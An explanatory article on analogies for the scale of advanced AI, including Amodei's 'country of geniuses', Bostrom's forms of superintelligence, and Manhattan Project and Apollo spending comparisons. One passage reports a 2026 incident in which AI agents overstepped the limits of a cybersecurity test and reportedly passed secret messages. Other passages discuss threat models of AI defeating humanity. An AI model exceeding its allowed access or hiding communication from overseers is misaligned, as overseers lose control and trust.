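# Analogies and metaphors for the scale of advanced AI capability

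## What these comparisons are and what they measure

A scale comparison is an analogy or metaphor meant to convey how much artificial intelligence can do, how fast it can do it, or what it costs to build. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Others compare the effort of building AI to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that produced the atomic bomb, or AI's likely effect on the economy to that of electricity or the steam engine. Company heads, officials, journalists and researchers all use these comparisons, partly because the direct measures (test scores, numbers of chips, calculations used in training) mean little to people outside the field.

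These comparisons measure different things. "The new electricity" describes how widely people will use AI, and "a nation of Nobel laureates" describes how clever it is, so people who use these comparisons often don't disagree even when they seem to.

### How an analogy works

An analogy explains one thing, the target, by comparing it to a more familiar thing, the source. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines it as a similarity between systems of relations, which can hold even when the things related look nothing alike. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) uses the standard classroom example, which compares an electric circuit to plumbing. Voltage corresponds to water pressure, current to the rate of flow, and a thin wire to a narrow pipe. A pupil who knows that narrow pipes let less water through can infer that thin wires let less current through.

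Gentner calls that step projecting an inference from source to target. It is why analogies save so much time, but it can also produce errors. Water pours out of a cut pipe, so a pupil may infer that current pours out of a cut wire, when in fact it stops. The pupil reaches this false conclusion by the same route as a true one, and nothing in the analogy distinguishes them. Gentner therefore adds an evaluation stage: the correspondences have to be consistent, the inferences must not contradict what people already know about the target, and they should bear on the question at hand. The second check is easy for a circuit, since anyone can cut a wire, but in analogies for advanced AI the target is often a system that nobody has built yet, so there may be nothing to check against.

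People are also not very good at choosing sources for analogies. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked participants to argue a case by analogy and checked whether they used popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy percent used the film when the case resembled it on the surface, but 30 percent did when the surface resemblance was low, although the underlying situation matched just as well. A chatbot converses in fluent sentences, so people probably think of comparing it to a person first, whether or not that is the best match for what the system does.

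Any source also emphasizes some features of the target and downplays others, which is called framing. *Metaphors for AI*, a survey by Brigitte Nerlich on her blog Making Science Public, traces one of the most used methods in studies of AI metaphor to George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, whose best-known example is argument as war. People who talk about attacking positions and defending claims easily overlook that two people arguing may be trying to understand something together. Scale comparisons have the same effect, often by accident. A speaker who mentions the Manhattan Project to convey a sum of money also brings in secrecy, a single government customer and a bomb.

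### Six quantities

A scale comparison can convey at least six quantities, and each leaves something important open.

| Quantity | Typical phrase | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | Better than a Nobel Prize winner | How many such minds can run, and at what price |
| Number of minds | Millions of copies at once | How good each copy is, and whether the work divides |
| Speed | A PhD thesis in an afternoon | Whether the thesis is any good |
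| Money and labour put in | Bigger than the Manhattan Project | What the money buys |
| Years of progress compressed | A century of science in a decade | Which sciences, and what else has to keep pace |
| Power relative to states | The new nuclear weapons | Which abilities the power comes from |

Many well-known phrases cover more than one row. "Country of geniuses" gives a level of ability and, more vaguely, a number. This makes the phrase efficient but hard to test, because a critic can dispute the level of ability while a defender is thinking of the number.

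Two comparisons contradict each other only if they give different values for the same quantity at the same time. Many disputes therefore look less like disputes once the comparisons are sorted by what they measure. "Companies are spending on the scale of a wartime megaproject" and "the product still makes mistakes a child would catch" can both be true, since the first is about inputs and the second about ability on certain tasks. "AI is like electricity, which took decades to change factories" and "a single model works through a library in an hour" can also both be true, since the first is about the pace of adoption and the second about processing speed.

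Power is the measure people most often confuse with ability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity could come to depend on machines in the same way. This comparison describes who decides what happens to whom. Readers tend to take it as a statement about how much cleverer the machines would be, but it gives no figure for that. A small advantage in ability might be enough to gain that power, or a large one might not, depending on numbers, resources and who moved first.

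### Faster, more and better

Superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, means an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general fields. The breadth matters, because computers have beaten people at single tasks such as arithmetic for a long time. Bostrom distinguishes three forms:

- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system.
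- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much better in kind, able to do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, illustrates the forms of superintelligence with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The guide also uses a thought experiment to show that a gain in one form isn't simply equivalent to the same gain in another. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner. Ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they found a clever way to split the search. "Ten times the intelligence" therefore has no single meaning, and nobody knows what it would mean for quality.

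Speed produces the most vivid examples. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage by Bostrom in which a copy of a human brain running 10,000 times faster than the original reads a book in seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. A thousand years of thinking would produce a thousand years of progress only if thinking were all that limited progress, but experiments, construction and clinical trials would take as long as before.

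In the lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the AI researcher Yorick Wilks made a similar complaint, using a phone directory as his example. A superfast mind, he said, could compute statistics about every name in it, but the hands turning the pages would move at the usual speed. Wilks also argued that speed can be mistaken for ability. On his account, IBM's Watson program won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* largely because it could press the button sooner than a human nervous system allows, so some of what audiences took for greater knowledge was faster reactions.

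Wilks also found it odd of Bostrom to claim that any one form of superintelligence could in time lead to the others, because he saw no reason why a faster mind should become a better one. This objection seems to misread Bostrom slightly. Bostrom claims that a superintelligence of any form could *develop the technology* for the others, much as a fast team of engineers might design a machine cleverer than any of them. But Wilks is right that getting from one form to another takes an extra argument. This matters for comparisons because a speaker who shows that AI is fast, or that it has many copies, has not yet shown that it is a genius.

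### The stock of metaphors

Comparisons of scale are a small share of the analogies people use for AI. *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies and sorts them into five categories. They cover what AI is ("essence", such as a brain, a black box or an alien), how it works ("operation", such as an evolutionary process or autocomplete on steroids), how people relate to it ("relation", such as a tool, an animal or a mirror), what people use it for ("function"), and its risks and side effects ("impact").

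In Maas's catalogue of 55 comparisons, those about scale are mainly under function and impact. Function includes the new electricity, the fourth industrial revolution, steroids for workers and the comparison with nuclear weapons. Impact includes the "revolutionary technology" whose effects might match those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and the driver of global catastrophe. A few entries elsewhere also imply enormous scale, such as "god-like AI" under essence and "next evolutionary stage" under relation. As Maas lists them, none of the 55 is about how many copies of a model can run at once or how fast each copy thinks, so the catalogue leaves out a large part of the present argument.

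Maas pairs each analogy with the policy concerns it tends to raise. The nuclear weapons analogy draws officials' attention to races between states and the spread of the technology to new countries, while the electricity analogy draws it to use across industries and to who gains and who loses. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* opens its summary of Maas with the same choice between strategic asset and enabling technology, and says the answer depends on which aspect a person cares about or wants to regulate. Both comparisons imply that AI is very important, but in different ways, so a minister who hears only one may set different priorities from a minister who hears only the other.

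Nerlich has tracked AI metaphors since Maas's review. In August 2024, with help from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Nerlich sorted the metaphors then in public use and found many that compared AI to crystal balls, oracles, wizards, assistants and Swiss army knives. A second list in 2025 included funhouse mirrors, snake oil and "theft-tech". Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025) describes the change as a move from hype to critique, with a few cautiously hopeful metaphors, such as the "interactive, tunable library", appearing late.

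Some of that shift may come from the method. Nerlich drew the 2024 list from public talk, much of it marketing and early enthusiasm, and the 2025 list from academic papers, and academics are likely to be harsher than advertisers in any year. A study by Cheng and colleagues, which Nerlich's survey also covers, gives better evidence on the general public. They collected over 12,000 metaphors from a nationally representative American sample over twelve months. During that time, people increasingly described AI as human-like and warm but less competent, which is roughly the opposite of what talk of geniuses would suggest.

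Nerlich also ranks metaphors by human-likeness. "Calculator for words" is near the bottom, interns and assistants are higher, geniuses and teachers are above them, and sorcerers and golems are at the top. This ranking does not measure capability, since a pocket calculator belongs at the bottom even though it is better at arithmetic than any human.

More recently, the metaphors have shifted from single machines to groups. Nerlich's (2026) reading guide in *Making sense of AI* includes "stochastic flock", a name for swarms of interacting AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). The name builds on "stochastic parrot", a phrase introduced in 2021 by critics who argued that language models string words together by probability without meaning anything by them.

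In July 2026 OpenAI's agents overstepped the limits of a large cybersecurity test, in what is now called the Hugging Face incident, named after the company that hosts AI models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used a group metaphor for it, describing three successive "AI civilisations" whose members passed secret messages and sacrificed themselves for the group. Contraptions' *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* contrasts this reading with that of security sceptics, who saw badly isolated software, exposed passwords and excessive access rights. A commentary from VUB, the Brussels university where Ann Dooms is a professor, calls Patel's framing anthropomorphic and a clever way to get attention.

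The two readings conflict less than they seem to. "Civilisation" describes what many agents did together, and "ordinary security failure" explains how they were able to do it. The record of more than 70,000 messages and files could support both. But the word "civilisation" also implies, without evidence, everything else people know about civilisations, such as that they last for centuries and have interests of their own.

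### Overstating and understating

Maas holds that a metaphor cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems fair for "black box" or "alien", but it is less convincing for scale comparisons, because most of them imply a number, even a vague one, and numbers can be wrong.

A comparison overstates AI when a listener who takes it at face value would come away with a higher figure for some quantity than the evidence supports, and understates AI when the figure would be too low. Bostrom's fast mind can be checked this way because the passage states its speed. In the same passage, the mind running at 10,000 times normal speed watches a teacup dropped by a friend fall for "several hours". A cup dropped from one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes at that speed, so the image overstates the time by a factor of two or three. The millennium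 of work in a day is more accurate, since eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over 900 years, provided the mind never sleeps. Neither result matters much for Bostrom's argument.

A comparison can only be judged exaggerated if the quantity being compared is stated. Calling a chatbot an intern understates how fast it writes and how much it has read, and possibly overstates how reliably it learns from a correction, so there is no answer to whether the comparison is too generous overall. For comparisons of spending, the unit also matters, because a sum that looks enormous in dollars can look modest as a share of GDP, the size of the whole economy, in the same year.

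The date of a comparison matters because AI systems change. Nerlich notes that some stock criticisms of chatbots, such as that they invent references, no longer fit modern models well, so a metaphor based on that fault may have been accurate when it was coined but understate what current systems can do. The date also helps readers tell descriptions from forecasts. In 2014, Bostrom was writing about machines that did not exist, so it would be unfair to fault his comparisons because later chatbots fall short of them. The opposite error, in which a company describes a product it already sells in language taken from a forecast, is probably more common.

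The comparisons below fall into four groups. The first likens AI to a population of expert minds, as Amodei does. The second compares the effort of building AI to megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The third compares AI's effects to those of earlier technologies, from fire and electricity to the machines of the Industrial Revolution. The fourth draws on other species, because its proponents think every comparison with human beings understates AI.

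## Advanced AI compared with a population of expert minds

The best-known comparison of AI with a population of expert minds is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei has since used the phrase to discuss cures for most diseases, a possible enemy state and a deadline for the American Congress.

### The six properties

In the 2024 essay, the phrase sums up a definition. Amodei calls a system "powerful AI" if it has six properties:

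1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. This sets the level of ability. Amodei's examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch.
2. It has every means of acting that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It can therefore order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions.
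3. It can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks and ask for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would. This makes it a worker, where a system that only answers questions is at most an adviser.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. This concedes a limit and then takes part of the concession back.
5. The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each reading and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software may hold it up. This adds number and speed.
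6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or together, as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work. This adds organisation.

The speed figure described systems that already existed, while the level of ability was a forecast. In a footnote, Amodei explains that the models of 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds, and that larger models had slowed this down about as much as faster chips had sped it up so far. In Bostrom's terms, the definition relies mostly on speed and numbers and less on quality, since each mind only has to be somewhat better than the best humans.

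The phrase conveys less than the definition. It expresses ability and number, but the word "datacenter" only hints at the lack of a body. It omits the speed, the use of a computer and the weeks of independent work, so someone who knows only the phrase could easily picture millions of brilliant minds waiting for questions.

### Why Amodei chose it

Amodei's first stated aim was precision, because the essay covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, which required a definite starting point. He found the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), too imprecise and too loaded with hype.

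Amodei also wanted to avoid the tone of science fiction. He argued that talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people take the claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. He also worried about sounding like a propagandist, or like a prophet leading people to salvation. The phrase suits these aims well because countries and Nobel Prizes are regularly in the news. The essays around it depart from them a little. The 2024 essay ends with a novel by Iain M. Banks, and Amodei admits in a footnote that this breaks his own rule. The January 2026 essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, and the June 2026 essay opens with a talking tree from *The Lord of the Rings*.

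The definition is imprecise in places. Amodei defines intelligence as a general ability to solve problems, and sets aside the dispute over whether it is one thing or several. He gives no test for "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", and most laureates are outstanding in only one field. His examples are easier to check than the standard itself, because a proof is either valid or not. Still, a six-part definition is much more precise than "AGI", and a critic can say which part a system fails to meet.

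The best argument for the comparison is that it corrects a misconception. Amodei reports that many biologists think of AI as a way to analyse data, and conclude that it can't help much when the data are poor. He calls this view the most common misconception he encounters. He asks them to imagine a virtual biologist instead, one who designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement. The model would direct people much as a senior scientist directs graduate students. If future systems work as he expects, a colleague is a better analogy than a statistics program, because people who picture a program won't think to ask what happens when AI chooses the experiments.

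The comparison also implies that advanced AI would have limits. Amodei argues that even a country of geniuses would have to build hardware and wait for biological experiments, so he rejects the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. But he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, so he also rejects the view that extra intelligence would add very little because data and social obstacles set the pace. Readers can follow both arguments without technical knowledge because they know roughly what clever people can and can't do, whereas the word "superintelligence" gives them nothing comparable to reason with. The comparison doesn't settle how much faster the work would go, which depends on what Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence.

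### From benefits to threat to deadline

"Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, presents its "country of geniuses in a datacenter" mainly as researchers. Amodei guesses that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. The essay also describes a coalition of democracies that would secure powerful AI before its rivals, but even there it treats the geniuses as a resource for whoever has them and hardly mentions their own aims.

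In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeats the six properties almost word for word and then asks the reader to take "country" literally. He imagines a country appearing in about 2027 with 50 million inhabitants, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. That is roughly the population of South Korea, while only about a thousand people have ever won a Nobel Prize. The new country takes ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. The reader has to assess it as the national security adviser of a major state.

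Amodei thinks the adviser should have five worries:

- What does the country want, and could it dominate the world by force or influence?
- If its people simply follow instructions, like mercenaries, could terrorists use them?
- Did a dictator or a company build it, and could that owner use it to seize power?
- If it is peaceful, could it still put masses of people elsewhere out of work, or concentrate wealth in a few hands?
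- Could the speed of the changes it causes destabilise everyone else?

Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is most useful for thinking about security, because security officials already know how to assess a state whose abilities they can estimate but whose intentions they can't. They assess the two separately and ask who is in charge. They can do this without deciding whether a machine really thinks, a question on which discussions of AI often get stuck. Amodei expects a competent official to call the country "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century", and says he wants to jolt people awake.

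He also says the analogy is weak on motives, since the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something quite alien, whereas the people of a real country have human ones. The picture changes as the essay goes on. The country becomes a stock of geniuses whom individuals can rent, then the property of one state's military, against which other countries would fare like mice fighting humans. In the part on jobs, the phrase mainly refers to breadth of ability, since a system that can do almost any mental work leaves displaced workers few similar jobs to move to. Each version suggests a different response. A government might try to deter a hostile state, but if individuals could rent geniuses, it would want checks on the customers.

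The second essay also makes stronger claims than the first, although the definition did not change. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most relevant fields became "much more capable" than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman. The speeds don't quite match. The definition gives 10 to 100 times human speed, while the exercise first mentions "hundreds of times" and then uses ten to one.

By February the phrase was being used as a milestone. Fortune (2026) reported that Dwarkesh Patel had asked why Anthropic didn't spend more aggressively if a country of geniuses was coming. Amodei was confident of reaching the milestone soon, but said that even a slight miscalculation about spending could ruin the company. Outlook Business' *India Has Central Role to Play Amid Challenges Around AI's Potential Misuse* reported that he told a summit in India the same month that the world was "increasingly close"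 to the country of geniuses "for most things". He also said that models were a few years from surpassing most humans at most tasks, which is a much lower standard than winning a Nobel Prize.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, noted that Amodei's January essay says only that powerful AI "could" be one or two years away. Mowshowitz worried that Amodei had been less careful elsewhere, and that people would decide he had made a stupid prediction if powerful AI did not exist by the end of 2027.

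In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to the full "country of geniuses". Later in the essay, he describes a country of 100 million, with ten million each working on military strategy, making drones, weapons research, intelligence and general science. He writes that a nation with powerful AI facing one without it, or even one three years behind, could be like Marines from the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen.

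When Amodei discusses what the law should require, he compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs rather than with a country of geniuses. He wants compulsory testing of the most advanced models, modelled on aviation safety, and says that stricter rules may be needed if AI comes to resemble nuclear material. He therefore uses the country analogy to argue that legislators should hurry, and a different one to propose the rules. That seems sensible, because regulators already have procedures for approving products such as aircraft and drugs, but none for licensing a country.

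Amodei's country has millions of inhabitants in 2024, 50 million in January 2026 and 100 million in June. Near the end of the January essay, he also imagines a world with "billions of intelligences". He gives a basis only for the first figure, which comes from the size he expected computer clusters to reach by about 2027. He introduces the 50 million with "imagine, say" and gives no reason for doubling it five months later, so both figures seem to be illustrations rather than measurements.

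### How a headline changed the claim

Many readers took the "country of geniuses" for a measurement. The day after the January essay appeared, Fortune published Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, whose headline continued, "Every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". Amodei had asked readers to suppose one such country, but the headline attributes to him an undated prediction about every cluster. It also equates his geniuses with Nobel Prize winners, although he described them as much more capable.

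The article itself is closer to the essay and restores the word "imagine". But it presents the line about the most serious threat in a century as Amodei's own warning. In the essay, the line comes from an imaginary official's report, though Amodei plainly agrees with it. Less than an hour later, Fortune published a second piece, Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026), whose headline includes no number other than the essay's length.

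Other outlets kept the supposition. Gizmodo introduced the passage as an analogy and quoted it with "suppose" and "imagine, say" intact. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted it in much the same way, but in a list of "specific warnings" under the label "AI with nation-state power", where a skimming reader could easily miss that it was hypothetical. Even Hagens, who calls the metaphor useful in *A Country of Geniuses*, treats the hypothetical number as part of it, summarising it as "a country of 50 million geniuses in a datacenter".

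Amodei's wording probably made it easier to turn his number into a false prediction, because the hedge is in the surrounding sentence and journalists quote numbers more often than the sentences around them. "Millions of copies" would have made a duller headline, but with the reason attached, it would have been harder to misrepresent in this way.

### Copies, researchers and PhDs

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made an early version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), but assumed an AI no cleverer than a person. He estimated that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. On this view, numbers alone could make AI dangerous, even if no copy were a genius.

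*Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes automated AI researchers whose combined output might match that of 100 million human researchers working day and night. The comparison covers a single profession because Aschenbrenner wanted to explain how AI could speed up its own development, and for that the copies need to be good at little besides machine-learning research. He also pointed out that the same chips could run fewer copies at higher speed.

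*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company runs 200,000 copies of a model, which the scenario treats as equal to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at 30 times normal speed. Unlike most analogies of this kind, the scenario separates the number of copies from the number of workers they are worth. It later borrows Amodei's phrase to say that OpenBrain has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

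When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, launched GPT-5 in August 2025, he compared it to a PhD-level expert in any subject. He said GPT-3 had been like a high-school student and GPT-4 like a college student. The comparison gives a level of ability but not a number of experts. Users could check it immediately because GPT-5 was available that day, while the other comparisons described systems that didn't exist yet. School levels are not a very exact scale, since Aschenbrenner had compared GPT-4 to a smart high-school student a year earlier.

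| Comparison | Ability of each mind | Number | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky (2022) | An ordinary capable person | Several hundred million, for about a year | No speed advantage needed |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | A human AI researcher | Equal to perhaps 100 million | Higher if fewer copies run |
| Amodei (2024) | Above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Millions | 10 to 100 times human speed |
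| *AI 2027* (2025) | The best human programmer | 200,000 copies, worth 50,000 people | 30 times human speed |
| Altman (2025) | A PhD-level expert in any subject | Not given | Not given |

Karnofsky's figure is far above the 200,000 copies in *AI 2027*, but he assumes much less ability in each copy, so his larger number doesn't make his claim bolder. Amodei's version is the most demanding because it has a high value in every column. That makes it the most vivid of the five, and also the easiest to refute, because the comparison would fail if a system fell short on ability alone.

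### What "country" adds to "geniuses"

Of these writers, only Amodei made a country his central image, while Aschenbrenner's researchers and OpenBrain's programmers are staff. A country has a common purpose, borders and power of its own, and readers will tend to assume that the AI systems have all three unless told otherwise.

The six properties don't establish that the copies share a purpose. They include the ability to cooperate if needed, but strangers can do that too. Millions of copies working for different customers would be more like a workforce than a nation, and one copy might draft a lawsuit while another drafted the defence. A better argument for unity comes from outside the definition. Amodei's January essay notes that AI systems share training methods and may all derive from a few base models, so the same fault could appear in many of them at once. Mowshowitz expects copies of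 one model to coordinate almost perfectly. If that is right, "country" understates their unity, because a nation of 50 million people would have far more disagreement.

The comparison with a country is weakest when it comes to borders. A data centre stands on an existing country's territory, under its laws, and usually belongs to a company. The same model can run in several countries at once. Amodei worries that governments could seize data centres on their soil, a risk that a foreign power does not face in the same way because it has its own territory. The adviser exercise feels natural partly because it places the threat abroad, but an American adviser might find that most of the AI systems were running in Virginia.

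The comparison is harder to judge on power. Amodei considers the lack of a body the best objection, and answers that AI could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, and help build more. He adds that people already get a lot done through others they have never met. This fairly answers the claim that an AI without a body must be harmless. But the copies would still have to acquire an army, a treasury or farmland, or get them from their owner, while a real country of 50 million would start out with them.

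Read strictly, the six properties describe a very large staff of geniuses who work remotely. "Country" is still defensible in the January exercise, because Amodei asks what the inhabitants want and who controls them without assuming the answers. In the June essay, the 100 million work for a nation that possesses them, so "workforce" would fit just as well.

Comparing AI to a country also suggests a population that changes slowly. Mowshowitz objects that a nation of geniuses in a data centre would immediately start building better AI, so asking how it would behave over several years is mostly the wrong question. Amodei expects some of this too. He wrote in January that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors, but in 2024 he had argued that limits other than intelligence would make the effects smaller than people imagine. The two disagree mainly about how long the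 country would stay its original size.

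## Advanced AI compared with the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Comparisons with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon in 1969, describe the effort of building advanced AI, whereas a "country of geniuses" describes what it might do once built. They are easier to test than most scale comparisons because historians know what both projects cost and the largest AI companies publish their spending.

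### From a recommendation to a presidential order

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made it the top recommendation of its yearly list that Congress "establish and fund" a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get*). The Commission wanted money and speed, and the comparison suits both. Martin and Halina had already written in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that the comparison implies that if AI matters as much as the bomb did, nobody should hesitate to spend without limit.

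Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). He was visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where the wartime project had enriched uranium. The Department of Energy and its national laboratories grew out of that project, so Wright's comparison also implied that the department should have a leading part in the AI race.

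President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science, on 24 November 2025. The order that created it, the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Energy Department to build a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI agents that would test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

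The Commission asked the government to acquire AGI, whereas Genesis applies AI to problems such as fusion energy, critical materials and semiconductors. The same comparison is now applied to both building the most powerful AI and using AI in laboratories.

Trump's wording is also careful. It compares the urgency and ambition of his project to those of the Manhattan Project, not the spending, and the order names no budget. The phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears six times, and a close variant once. This is normal legal language, since a president can't appropriate money, but Franklin Roosevelt paid for the early bomb research from special discretionary funds so that nobody would have to defend it before Congress (Wellerstein, 2013, *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*).

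Other officials preferred Apollo, or used both. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), Wright appealed for unity, saying that the country's best minds and industries had answered the call "from the Manhattan Project to the Apollo mission" and that the United States was calling on them again. The programme depends on 17 national laboratories, about 40,000 departmental staff, universities and private companies, and Wright cannot simply order the universities and companies to take part. Its stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

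Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described Genesis as the largest marshalling of federal scientific resources since Apollo, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s moonshot*. Apollo is an easier precedent to celebrate than a weapon, although Wellerstein points out that many Americans at the time thought it was extravagant Cold War propaganda.

By October 2026 the comparisons had changed again. The White House titled its fact sheet *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026), a comparison limited to this century, which leaves out the Manhattan Project and Apollo. At the announcement Kratsios, quoted in IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026), referred to the reshaping of federal research after the Second World War. That may be a better match for Genesis than the Manhattan Project, because the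 post-war reform changed who paid for American science and through which institutions, and Genesis is also largely a reorganisation. The comparison also gives Genesis legitimacy by associating it with a reform that most scientists regard as a success.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner takes the comparison more literally than any of these officials. In "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the American government will take charge of building superintelligence, that the leading companies will merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), that Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and that democracies will form a coalition.

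His reasons are mainly about control. He thinks start-ups cannot defend themselves against all-out espionage, so private efforts would in effect hand superintelligence to the Chinese Communist Party. He wants a sane chain of command and objects to "random CEOs" holding "the nuclear button". He also thinks only a government could manage the safety problems once AI starts speeding up its own development.

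Officials mostly invoke the Manhattan Project for its reputation, while Aschenbrenner also wants AI development to be organised like it. His claim is open to more objections, but it is also clearer because readers can check whether it has come true. As of late 2026, the leading AI labs have not merged and Congress has not appropriated trillions of dollars for AI.

### What the comparison conveys well

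Even critics admire the speed of the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein calls the progress from "table-top science" in 1939 to a weapons industry in 1945 nearly miraculous, and Martin and Halina marvel that the project produced two types of working bomb in three years. Governments are usually slow with new technology, and the Manhattan Project is the best-known exception. An official who believes that AI will decide the military balance can cite it to argue that ordinary budgets and timetables are inadequate, and an audience can follow the argument without technical knowledge.

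The way the Manhattan Project was organised is also a good argument for the comparison. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, emphasises that scientists supplied the breakthroughs while the Army built and guarded the secret cities and ran the logistics and counterintelligence. On this reading, a government can run a Manhattan Project for AI without designing any models, by supplying the electricity, land and protection from spies that companies may struggle to secure alone.

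An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares the specialised chips needed for advanced AI to the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb, since neither can be built without its scarce physical input. This dependence is easy to miss for people who think of AI as software that anyone can copy for free. Comparing AI to a megaproject draws attention to the factories, power lines and supply chains that make up a large part of what AI companies are building.

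Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated what a national AI project might achieve. They assumed that the American government would start it, that it would combine private computing resources, and that its spending on computing would reach a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. To match Apollo's share, they used $244 billion a year for three years. They set aside a fifth of this for costs other than hardware. They also assumed that chips would deliver 30 percent more calculations per dollar each year, and that a training run would last 100 days and use 40 percent of the chips' capacity.

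This came to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. A second method, which extrapolated the chip maker Nvidia's sales, gave about 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average.

They also estimated that merging existing resources alone would make larger models possible about a year sooner. Rival companies divide their chips among several models, while a single project could use them all to train one. The argument for combining projects therefore doesn't depend on the argument for more funding, and by 2026 it is the stronger of the two because the companies already have the funding.

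### How much bigger than the Manhattan Project?

The best available figure for AI spending in 2026 comes from four companies' forecasts of their capital expenditure, or spending on lasting assets, here mostly data centres and chips. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the forecasts as of the end of October: $220 billion for Amazon, $195 to $205 billion for Google, $135 to $145 billion for Meta and $170 billion for Microsoft. The total is $720 to $740 billion, with a midpoint of $730 billion, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. By the end of September the four companies had already spent over $515 billion, most of the forecast total.

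The comparison then takes five steps:

1. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time. Martin and Halina convert this to about $30 billion in 2019 money, and inflation since then brings it to roughly $36 billion.
2. Dividing $730 billion by $36 billion gives about 20. In dollars, the four companies are spending the cost of 20 Manhattan Projects in one year.
3. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American GDP, according to Berg and Ho. They put that share at about $122 billion in mid-2025, which implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion. If GDP has grown by about 5 percent since then, inflation included, it is now about $32 trillion.
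4. On that assumption, $730 billion is about 2.3 percent of GDP.
5. Dividing 2.3 by 0.4 gives a little under six. Apollo's peak, when NASA received about 0.8 percent of GDP, gives a little under three.

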